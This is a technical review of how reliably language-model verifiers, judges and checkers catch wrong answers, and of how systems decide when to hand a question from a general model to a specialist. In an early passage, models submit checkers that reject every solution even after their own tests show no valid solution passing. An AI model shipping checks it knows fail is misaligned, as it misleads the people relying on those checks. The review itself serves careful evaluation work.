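Checkers written by language models reject valid solutions more often than they accept invalid ones. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked for a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid ones. The average acceptance rate for valid solutions was highest, at 79 percent, on tasks that required only the right function calls. It was 40 percent on software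 repairs and 28 percent on tasks judged by their effect on a simulated environment.

In each of four sets of 222 checkers written by GPT-6-astra, the highest-scoring model, between 68 and 75 checkers rejected every solution they received. These accounted for about 94 percent of all false rejections. The remaining checkers therefore rejected only about 3 percent of valid solutions, so the average false rejection rate of around 30 percent describes almost none of the checkers. A checker that rejects everything has a perfect record on invalid solutions, but its rejections carry no information. Running it on one solution known to be valid would identify it.

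The models tested their own checkers but still submitted them with these faults. Some tried only solutions that fitted their own mistaken assumption, and others submitted the checker even though no valid solution had ever passed. In one shopping task, the checker identified office items using a keyword list that left out headphones, so it miscounted the items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its overall score by about one point or less.

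### Language models as judges

Language-model judges lean towards accepting answers in most of the studies Gupta and Joshi collected. The scoring model AceMath-7B-RM is a clear exception, as it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. Some judges can also wrongly accept text that has no content.

In *VerifyBench* (a different benchmark from VerifierBench), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared judges trained for verification with general ones on nearly 4,000 university-level and competition questions. The model QwQ-32B wrote all the answers, and experts decided whether each one matched the reference answer. The judges also saw the reference answer and had to reply in at most eight tokens (a few words). The table compares xVerify-9B-C, the specialist with the highest overall accuracy, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model.

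| Subject | Specialist: accuracy | Specialist: right answers rejected | General: accuracy | General: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.0% | 45.9% | 78.2% | 8.0% |
| Physics | 93.8% | 7.2% | 86.7% | 1.8% |
| Chemistry | 96.3% | 5.5% | 89.5% | 17.8% |
| Biology | 90.0% | 8.9% | 68.7% | 17.0% |
| Overall | 91.0% | 15.2% | 83.5% | 6.3% |

The specialist was more accurate in every subject, but in mathematics it rejected nearly half of the right answers. About 45 percent of the benchmark's answers were right, so the overall figures imply that the specialist accepted roughly 4 percent of wrong answers and the general model roughly 25 percent.

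The specialist is therefore worse for overruling a strong model, even though it is the more accurate judge. A rejection by the specialist divides the odds that an answer is right by about 6, while a rejection by the general model divides them by about 12. If the error rates were the same on yes-or-no questions, the general model could usefully reverse the answers of a model that is up to about 92 percent accurate, and the specialist only up to about 86 percent. In chemistry and biology, the specialist made fewer false rejections and was also more accurate, so it was the better choice for any purpose. Larger models did not always make fewer false rejections. A general model from the same family with 32 billion parameters rejected 38 percent of the right chemistry answers, about twice as many as the 7-billion version.

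### Hard questions and strong models

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether an answer is right, rather than just compare the two. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without reference answers. The harder the problem, the more often the judges rejected right answers, but their success in rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi put the rejection rate for right answers at 49.0 percent in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest.

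Judges seem to reject correct answers because they solve the problem themselves and then compare. When a judge's own solution is wrong, a correct answer looks like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found an error of this kind in 39.1 percent of the false rejections on hard problems.

With a false rejection rate of 49 percent, the model would have to be less than 67 percent accurate on those questions for reversing its rejected yes-or-no answers to improve accuracy, even if the judge caught every wrong answer. Models are also less accurate on hard questions, so overriding them may still improve accuracy there. But the average false rejection rate over all four quarters is far lower than 49 percent, and using it would make the judge's rejections look much more trustworthy than they are on the questions where people most want a check.

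Verifiers are also more likely to accept a wrong answer when a stronger model wrote it. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves or make visible mistakes. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks correct.

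If the false rejection rate stays the same, that fall from 68 to 17 percent makes a rejection four times weaker as evidence. Judges accepted right answers from strong models slightly more often, which offsets part of the loss. But overruling a stronger model also requires stronger evidence. A better judge may not solve the problem. With strong models, GPT-4o improved results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did, because both missed most of the errors.

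Matching rules also get worse as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that the rules rejected more right answers from stronger models. They attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. A team that upgrades its model can therefore expect a matching rule to reject more right answers and a judge without references to accept more wrong ones.

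### Mistakes that model and verifier share

Asking a model to check its own answer is the easiest form of verification, but also the one in which the checker is most likely to share the answerer's errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied self-checking in six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. Across five datasets, the models accepted an average of 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones.

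A lenient judge would produce the same pattern without any shared mistakes. To distinguish leniency from shared mistakes, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, with the authorship hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would then accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

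When the models solved the question afresh without seeing the proposed answer, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0 percent of cases. Hiding the answer prevents a model from simply agreeing with it, but the second attempt is still mostly not an independent check.

Asking a narrower question helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which the models' simple second look often failed to do. Where the first and second answers differed, the system identified the smallest visible difference between them and asked the model to report only what the image showed on that point. This withdrew 23.9 percent of the false acceptances and 12.1 percent of the correct ones. In total, it caught 2,809 errors and lost 1,064 right answers.

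Using a different company's model as the judge reduces the problem less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven families and asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli measured how strongly each two judges' errors were correlated and converted the average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

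k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 percent of them. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9 percent of their unanimous verdicts. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

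People also disagree about some of the sentence pairs, so some of the errors counted here are minority opinions, but this seems to explain little of the result. When Kohli grouped the pairs into three levels of human disagreement, differences in level accounted for only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy, even with the right answers available, closed at most 11 percent of the gap. Under the earlier log-odds rule, adding nine full weights for a unanimous panel would therefore greatly overstate the case for an override.

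### When the evidence itself is misleading

Two systems can also share an error because they read the same faulty tool output. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents with dates in 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". A model that tells the user the archive has 20 such documents has read this message correctly, and a verifier that compares the answer with the message accepts it.

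The tool had worked as designed, but the code that turned its result into text was faulty. Another tool printed that it had searched the full text of a document when it had searched only the first million characters. In seven documents, some words first appeared after that point.

Jeffries tested the effect of wording by changing only the report, keeping the tool's result and a false answer fixed. The clearer version added what the original had left out: what the tool had searched, whether the list was complete, or which values were estimates. For these three kinds of omission, three verifier models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the original wording and rejected it all 90 times with the clearer wording.

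Clearer wording barely helped with a fourth kind of fault, in which document numbers could be mistaken for scanned-page numbers. Verifiers accepted 18 of 30 false answers before the rewording and 14 of 30 after it. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction, for instance by rejecting a document number where a scanned-page number belongs.

A further test used 46 false answers that models had written after reading incomplete reports about search coverage or the number of results. It varied the question put to the verifier and the evidence available to it. The table gives the share of verdicts in which the verifier accepted the false answer.

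| Question to the verifier | Tool's report only | Report plus the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers could catch these errors only when they had facts that the model had lacked. Asking a better question made no difference without better evidence, and the evidence was only partly effective when the question was wrong. In the archive example, a short script that counts the matching records would be a more useful verifier than a second language model reading the same report.

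Jeffries chose cases from faults already known in one system, so the percentages don't show how common such reports are. But a search of two popular open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, found a similar fault in each.

### How to measure a verifier

A published error rate describes one verifier, one model's answers and one mix of questions. Changing only the model can make the figure useless, as the fall from 68 to 17 percent shows. A team deciding whether a verifier should overrule its model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rate on that model's answers to questions like those it will get in use.

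The two errors need separate measurements because a verifier that accepts every answer can still have high overall accuracy. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that judges statements about clinical trials and uses a verifier to check each answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the verifier's accuracy was 98.0 percent on questions of cause and effect and 49.1 percent on questions that combine several facts, such as drug, dose and diagnosis. The answers it checked had the same accuracy. The two figures match for all four models and all four kinds of question, as they would if the verifier accepted every answer. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the verifiers as nearly perfect at flagging violations.

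Measuring both kinds of error requires reviewing accepted and rejected answers. Experts can seldom review every answer, but a sample from each group is enough. In an invented example, a verifier accepts 9,000 of a model's 10,000 answers and rejects 1,000, and experts review 200 from each group.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Right among those reviewed | 194 | 70 |
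| Estimated right in the whole group | 8,730 | 350 |
| Estimated wrong in the whole group | 270 | 650 |

The verifier rejected 350 of the model's estimated 9,080 right answers, a false rejection rate of about 4 percent. It accepted 270 of the model's estimated 920 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 29 percent.

The second estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only six wrong answers among the 200 accepted ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 1 to 6.5 percent, which puts the false acceptance rate between roughly 13 and 47 percent. The decision about overriding depends more directly on the sample of rejected answers, of which 35 percent were right, with an interval of about 28 to 42 percent. Even the upper end is below one half, so reversing the rejected answers on yes-or-no questions would improve this model's results on average.

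That conclusion may still fail for a particular class of cases. If most of the 70 wrongly rejected answers came from one subject or answer format, the override would do harm there while appearing to help overall. The first split should be by difficulty, which strongly affects false rejections. Difficulty can be estimated without knowing the answers, and Zhou and colleagues found the same trends when they did this. The next splits should be by subject and answer format, and each class needs enough reviewed cases of its own.

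Random samples can miss valid answers of an unusual form. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition in a checker back to the task's requirements, then testing it with a solution that differs only in something the task permits. One of their examples is a software repair that edits a different file from the expected one. Counting the cases where the verifier crashed or returned no verdict separately also helps, because some software treats a crash as a rejection, which can make a broken checker look strict.

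Error rates must be measured again whenever the model or the verifier's settings change. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording the verifier's version and configuration with every result. They also recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, because the model's answers change in between.

A verifier's measured error rate depends on who decides which answers were right. Reviewers need access to the database itself, because if those in the archive example had read only the line "Found 20 document(s)", they would have marked the wrong answer as correct and recorded the verifier's false acceptance as a success.

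## When is the general model's own confidence enough to decide who answers?

Calling a specialist on every question takes time and money, so many systems check the general model's confidence first and let the specialist answer only when that confidence is low. This works well for some pairs of models, but with others it sends the specialist mainly questions that the specialist gets wrong.

### Chow's rule

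In the simplest version of the problem, there is no specialist, and the general model either answers or abstains. Chow gave the optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining, the model should abstain when the probability that its best answer is right is below 1 − c. This is the earlier threshold of L/(1 + L) in different units.

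With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if its chance of being correct is above 80 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a more precise estimate is unnecessary, since 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same decision. Badly scaled confidence therefore does no harm here as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

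Chow's rule also gives the fewest errors for any number of abstentions. If a system answered a case with a 60 percent chance of being right and withheld one with a 70 percent chance, swapping the two would reduce its expected errors without changing the number of abstentions. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate at each threshold. If raising the threshold from 80 to 82 percent withholds another 1,000 answers, about 190 of those would have been wrong. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without anyone checking an answer.

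The general model's confidence is enough to decide who answers only if it equals the model's true chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which rejects an input when confidence falls below a single threshold, stops being optimal when the confidence estimates are off. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved results on remote-sensing images. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence for both wheat and barley but is right 95 percent of the time on wheat and 70 percent on barley. It then needs a higher threshold for barley.

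### Handing the case to another model

A cascade passes a question to a second model instead of abstaining. In the standard design, the first model answers if the probability it assigns to its top answer exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the second model answers. This decision does not depend on the second model's skill.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the optimal rule, which takes both models into account. The system should hand a case over when

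P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of calling the second model, measured in right answers. If the two chances are 85 and 60 percent and a call costs 0.05, handing over gains 0.20 of a right answer on average. A wrong decision costs exactly the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so mistakes near the break-even point do little harm. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right.

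The first model's confidence estimates its own chance of being right, but not the second model's. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this is still enough if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the second model's. Handing over the cases where the first model is least confident is then optimal for any number of handovers, and the designer only has to choose the threshold.

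A handover helps most where the first model is least confident whenever the second model is equally reliable on every case. This can also hold when the second model's reliability varies. Suppose the first model answers 90 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones correctly, while the second answers 95 and 80 percent correctly. A handover then gains 5 points on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, where the first model's confidence is lower. A small general model paired with a larger one often fits this pattern.

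A specialist can reverse the ranking. In this invented example, half of the cases lie within the specialist's range of competence.

| | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| General model's chance of being right | 70% | 50% |
| Specialist's chance of being right | 95% | 10% |
| General model's lead | −25 points | +40 points |

The general model is less confident outside the specialist's range, even though its lead over the specialist is larger there. With a confidence threshold of 0.60, the general model therefore answers the cases on which the specialist is excellent and hands over the ones on which the specialist does very poorly.

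| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General model always | 60.0% |
| Specialist always | 52.5% |
| Specialist when the general model's confidence is below 0.60 | 40.0% |
| Specialist on a random half of cases | 56.3% |
| Specialist in range, general model elsewhere | 72.5% |

The confidence rule does much worse than picking cases at random, and no other threshold does better than leaving the specialist out. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the general model's confidence in this example is already perfectly calibrated.

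Jitkrittum and colleagues gave the first demonstration with real models in 2023, using image classifiers. The general model was a small network trained on every class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The specialist was a larger network trained on all the images in 119 dog classes and a varying share of the other images. When the specialist had been trained on all the other images too, using the general model's confidence alone worked about as well as comparing both models' confidence. When it had been trained on only 4 or 2 percent of them, the comparison was clearly more accurate when the same number of images were handed over. Under the comparison rule, the images handed to the specialist were mainly of dogs, while using the general model's confidence alone also sent it images of other things.

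Comparing both models' confidence means running both on every image, which defeats the purpose of a cascade built to save money. The expense may be acceptable in a system built for reliability if the specialist is cheap to run. But the comparison also relies on the specialist's confidence falling on unfamiliar images. The dog specialist's training data included a few images of other things, which many specialists' training data lacks. An alternative is to train a handover rule on past cases to predict when the specialist will do well. The rule can use the fact that the general model recognises a dog, even when that model can't name the breed.

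### Questions that are hard for both models

The first model's confidence can also be low on questions that neither model can answer. In another of the 2023 experiments, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in some classes. Both models then performed no better than chance on those classes, but images from them were still passed to the second model because the first model's confidence was low.

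Language models can also pass difficult questions to one another. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight mostly older models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia, short factual questions and programming. It used nine scores, computed from each model's own output, to decide when to hand over a question. Five used the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and four were small predictors trained on past answers.

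For each budget, Bouchard chose the models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. These gains are relative to a fixed budget, so they do not mean that a cascade is more accurate than the best model regardless of price.

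Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a score contributes. It compares handing over the least confident cases with handing over the same number at random, averaged over every possible number of handovers. In a two-model cascade, the average gain in accuracy is G₁ − G₂, where for each model

G = π × (1 − π) × (AUROC − 0.5)

Here π is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Both AUROCs use the first model's confidence. The first AUROC measures how well that confidence separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the second AUROC measures how well it separates the second model's. If the two models are equally accurate and the first model's confidence predicts the success of both equally well, the gain is zero.

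In the specialist example, the general model's confidence predicts whether its own answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.60, and whether the specialist's are correct with an AUROC of 0.93. That makes G₁ 0.025 and G₂ 0.106, so giving the specialist the least confident cases loses about 8 points on average compared with choosing cases at random.

Bouchard's measurements show a milder form of the same effect. One score came from a predictor trained on the text of questions and answers. On competition mathematics, its AUROC was 0.75 for the first model's answers and 0.73 for the second's. On general knowledge, the figures were 0.67 and 0.60. The score detected the first model's errors better in mathematics than in general knowledge, but using it to decide handovers gained only 0.3 points over random handover in mathematics, compared with 1.4 points in general knowledge.

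Bouchard isolated the cause by simulating scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for the first model's answers, better than any of the real scores. When the score reflected only whether the first model was right, two-model cascades in mathematics gained 2.9 points over random handover. When it mostly reflected how many other models had failed the question, its AUROC for the second model's answers rose from 0.72 to 0.93, and the gain became a loss of 0.7 points. A high AUROC for the model's own errors is therefore not enough to justify using that score to decide which cases to hand over.

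### A baseline that needs no model

If confidence mostly tracks difficulty, a simpler signal may be able to replace it. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They sampled ten answers to each question from a small model, grouped them by meaning and measured how much the answers disagreed. On arithmetic problems generated for the study, this disagreement predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another.

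They then tried a baseline that used no model and simply multiplied the number of digits in a problem by the number of operations. Its AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.83. Ten samples from a language model had provided no more information than simple code could get from the question.

On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the same signal reached an AUROC of 0.87, well above the 0.65 of a difficulty baseline that counted the calculation steps in the reference solution. The disagreement between samples therefore carried information about the particular question. The AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 alone would not have shown which of the two results was useful.

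On 250 GSM8K problems, the small model answered 37.2 percent correctly and the large one 48.4 percent. Handing the large model the 56 percent of questions with the most disagreement raised accuracy to 52.8 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for a random selection of the same size. The handovers corrected about 45 answers and replaced about 6 correct answers with wrong ones. The cascade also beat the large model alone, because the small model kept some questions that it had answered correctly and the large one would have got wrong.

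The share of such questions limits how much a handover rule can improve on the large model. They made up 8.8 percent of the GSM8K problems but only 2.1 percent of the generated arithmetic, so even a perfect rule could have gained 2.1 points on the arithmetic. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend calculating this limit before testing any signal.

They also distinguish between predicting that the small model is wrong and predicting that a handover will correct it. On GSM8K, the AUROC for the second task was only 0.73. Both models solve the easiest questions and fail on the hardest, so handovers help most on questions of medium difficulty. In a small trial on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both models were wrong 72 percent of the time. For those questions, looking up the answers would have been more useful than handing over to the larger model.

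Even a good confidence signal can cost more to obtain than it saves. Taking ten samples per question made the GSM8K cascade 39 percent more expensive than calling the large model every time, if cost is proportional to model size. Five samples worked about as well as ten and cost slightly less than always using the large model.

### What the second model adds

A model's own confidence may be enough when the goal is to match a larger model at lower cost. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring educational assessments. A small model stated its confidence, and a larger one from the same family took the cases below a threshold. With Claude models, the cascade cut costs by 76 percent and the typical delay by 61 percent. Its agreement score was 0.017 lower than the large model's, but the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005,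 so a modest loss is possible but not clearly shown.

Improving on the second model is harder. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheap judge called Jev graded work and passed its low-confidence cases to a fallback judge. Such a cascade can beat the fallback judge only on cases that Jev keeps and grades correctly but the fallback would have got wrong. The best cascade for each set of graded work had at most 14 such cases. Other judges repeated between 80.5 and 92.8 percent of the errors Jev made with its highest confidence, so passing those cases on would seldom have corrected them.

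Even accurate models also differ in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. In *System Switch* (2026), fast models answered 600 questions about commands in a game and could hand questions to a slower reasoning model. For the two most accurate models without task-specific training, using confidence to choose which questions to hand over was no better than choosing at random. Confidence was more informative for a model trained for the game, and handing over its least confident cases worked better than handing over random ones. But this model was also more accurate than the reasoning model, and handing over those cases never beat keeping them all.

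A less accurate second model can still help if it does well on the cases that the first is unsure about. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) started with the strongest judge and handed its least confident cases to weaker ones. For three kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements by a language model), accuracy was highest when the first judge handed over 20 to 30 percent of cases. For a fourth kind, handing over any cases made the results worse. The best percentage to hand over therefore depends on the kind of error, and a single confidence threshold would hand over too many cases of one kind or too few of another.

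### Specialists and general models in medical imaging

The specialist in the invented example drops from 95 to 10 percent outside its range. Medical imaging is a good test of whether real specialists do this, because researchers have trained many models on medical images and compared them with general ones.

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, 2025) compared 18 models on 12 public datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. Some models diagnosed disease from images, and others answered questions about images. They tested the models both as released and after light adaptation, which trained a small part of the model on local examples. They counted a kind of image as unfamiliar to a specialist if it was rare or missing in the specialist's reported training data.

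| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Questions about images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Both as released | Specialists ahead by 4 points (−3 to 11) | Specialists ahead by 7 points (1 to 12) |
| Adapted general models against specialists as released, on familiar images | General models ahead by 18 points (5 to 31) | General models ahead by 9 points (3 to 14) |
| Both adapted, on unfamiliar images | General models ahead by 5 points (−1 to 11) | General models ahead by 6 points (0 to 11) |

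The brackets give 95 percent intervals, and AUROC measures how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it. As released, the specialists had a clear lead only on questions about images. In diagnosis, their lead varied by dataset and was often largest on the kinds of image that the specialist had trained on.

Light adaptation changed the ranking. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, it raised the general models' average AUROC from 50.4 percent, which is chance level, to 84.5 percent, close to the best specialist's.

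The evidence for unfamiliar images is weaker than for familiar ones, since both intervals in the last row reach zero. On PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, the best adapted general model scored 86.7 percent and the best adapted specialist 81.3 percent, a small gap for a test set of only 56 images. There were also exceptions, such as LLaVA-Med, a specialist that did well on a type of retinal scan its training had not included. None of these specialists lost accuracy outside its range as sharply as the invented one does, and when the general model's lead there is smaller, wrongly handing a question to the specialist lowers accuracy less.

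Later studies are also mixed. *FOCUS* (2026) evaluated 532 combinations of model, dataset, task and method on retinal images. General image models did better than ones pretrained on eye images when the photographs came from a different device, though the patients and the mix of labels had also changed. But among multimodal language models, the medical ones were substantially better than the general ones. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a small medical model clearly outperformed the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash on CT-RATE, a collection of CT scans it had not trained on. A specialist model can therefore do well outside its training datasets, but this probably depends on how much a new case has in common with them.

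Another way to look for the limits of a specialist's range is to compare easy and hard images of the same kind. In *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025) had specialist models and Gemini's image generator outline polyps, breast tumours and retinal blood vessels. The Dice score measures how well an outline overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100 percent. The easy cases are the 5 percent on which the specialist scored highest, and the hard cases are the 5 percent on which it scored lowest.

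| Task | Easy: specialist | Easy: Gemini | Hard: specialist | Hard: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 97.4% | 87.7% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| Breast tumours | 95.2% | 70.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% |
| Retinal vessels | 91.5% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 28.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the general model is more robust on hard polyp and tumour cases. But they chose those cases because the specialist had failed on them, which favours any other model that fails on different cases, even one that is worse overall. An outline with a 21 or 24 percent score is also of little use to a doctor. The result for blood vessels is more convincing, because the specialist stayed far ahead even on its own worst cases. Since finding the hard cases required the correct outlines, a working system can't use this comparison to decide when to switch models.

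Another approach combines the two kinds of model, so no handover is needed. In *Super-Generalist*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match CT scans with written reports while also learning to outline organs and lesions, as specialist models do. Its average AUROC over 54 abdominal diseases was 90.1 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the best purely general model. This approach requires expert outlines and new training, so it isn't an option for a team that can only call an existing general model.

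### Recognising a case outside the specialist's range

A system that keeps its models separate needs a way to estimate whether a case is in range. In the invented example, handing over a case gains 25 points if it is in range and loses 40 if it isn't. If nothing is deducted for the call itself, handing over helps on average only when the probability that the case is in range is above 40/65, or about 62 percent.

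Suppose a detector recognises 90 percent of the cases in the specialist's range and wrongly lets through 20 percent of the others. When half of all cases are in range, sending the specialist the cases the detector lets through raises accuracy from 60 to about 67 percent. When only one case in ten is in range, the same detector lowers accuracy by five points, because most of the cases it lets through are ones the specialist can't handle. A test set made up mainly of in-range cases would hide this problem.

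The specialist produces a confidence score with each answer, but that score may not be a reliable way to detect inputs outside its domain. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 100 percent among the classes it was trained on. Given a picture of a bus, a dog classifier still has to assign all of that probability to breeds, and it may not have been trained to spread it evenly.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how well a narrow judge's confidence predicts its errors on different kinds of cases. JEV chooses the better of two responses and sends uncertain cases to a larger model, GPT-6. On easy pairs, its confidence separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.870. This fell to 0.764 on hard pairs, where the worse response was more elaborate. On prose without a reference answer, the AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance.

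JEV's error rate at the same stated confidence also varied with the kind of pair. When its confidence was at least 90 but below 95 percent, JEV was wrong on 7 of 136 pairs with matching styles and 26 of 151 hard pairs. A stricter threshold of 99 percent matched GPT-6's accuracy on the hard pairs, but it required handing over 76 percent of them. No threshold would have helped on the prose. A specialist's low confidence is still a reason to avoid its answer, but its high confidence is good evidence only on kinds of cases where someone has already checked how reliable that confidence is.

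Facts recorded with a case are often a safer guide. A file may show whether an image is an X-ray or an ultrasound scan and which machine produced it, and ordinary code can compare this with a list of the conditions under which the specialist passed its tests. This check misses differences that nobody recorded. Zhong and colleagues note that their division into familiar and unfamiliar images ignores differences between scanners, hospitals and patient populations.

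A statistical test can consider many features of a case at once. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) first reweights the data separately for each model, giving more weight to the cases that model handles well. It then hands a case to the specialist if the case is sufficiently more typical of the specialist's reweighted data than of the general model's. In the simplest version, a case's weight falls exponentially with the model's expected error. In the invented example, the general model's weight divided by the specialist's is 0.78 for cases in range and 1.50 for the others, so a cut-off of 1 separates the two groups perfectly.

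Soen and colleagues prove that this version, with a suitable cut-off, makes the same decisions as the optimal handover rule. In practice, the system has to estimate the ratio from past cases where both models' results are known, so the estimate is a guess for any kind of case missing from those records.

Checking whether similar past questions exist can cover that gap. Pishehvar and colleagues stored past questions with both models' results, then predicted the outcome of each new question from the most similar stored ones. In two runs, they mistakenly used one model to convert the stored questions into numbers and a different model for the new ones. The system kept making predictions, in one case worse than chance, but the average similarity to the nearest stored questions fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, which exposed the mistake. The team then added an automatic warning for low similarity.

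High similarity is less informative. On generated arithmetic, the neighbours' results predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908, because similar questions were almost always equally difficult. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.518, barely above chance. Two word problems can share a topic and most of their vocabulary while one needs far more steps than the other. The specialist may therefore still get a new case wrong when it resembles past successes. Checking whether similarity predicted success on earlier cases of that kind would show how much weight to give it.

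## Can the handover rule be learned, and what can be guaranteed?

The best handover rule compares the general model's chance of being right with the specialist's. Both chances are unknown, but many systems have records of past cases in which both answered and the right answer later became known. Learning a handover rule from such records is called learning to defer. In papers on this method, "the expert" is whoever or whatever receives the case, which can be a person, a specialist model or a more expensive general model.

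### An extra output for "let the expert answer"

The standard method comes from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). A classifier normally has one output for each possible answer, and this method adds another that means "let the expert answer". The network turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, and the system follows the output with the largest share.

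Each training case consists of an input, the right answer y and the expert's answer m. Training tries to make the following loss small:

−ln q(y) − [m = y] × ln q(defer)

Here q(y) is the share on the right answer and q(defer) is the share on the extra output. The square bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second rewards a handover only when the expert is right.

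Suppose a network reads a chest X-ray from a patient with pneumonia and gives 0.5 to pneumonia, 0.2 to healthy and 0.3 to handing over. If the radiologist said "healthy", the handover term drops out and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training then raises the share on pneumonia and lowers the other two. If the radiologist said "pneumonia", the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3, or 1.90, and it would be smallest with 0.5 on pneumonia and 0.5 on handing over. Pneumonia is already at 0.5, so training mainly moves weight from "healthy" to handing over.

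With unlimited data and a network that can fit any pattern, these adjustments settle at an average. For inputs like this one, let η be the probability that a given answer is right and e the probability that the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is smallest when each answer's share is η/(1 + e) and the share for handing over is e/(1 + e). The denominators are the same, so the system hands over exactly when e is at least as large as the highest η, which is the optimal rule when there is no penalty for calling the expert. If the probabilities are 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for healthy, and the expert is right 80 percent of the time, the shares are 0.33 for pneumonia, 0.22 for healthy and 0.44 for handing over, so the system hands over. If the expert is right half the time, the shares are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the network answers.

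A team could also estimate the two chances separately and compare them, but joint training helps when the classifier is too simple to do well everywhere. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier's boundary must be a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fails to separate the labels in either. Joint training lets it ignore the group the expert handles and fit the other one.

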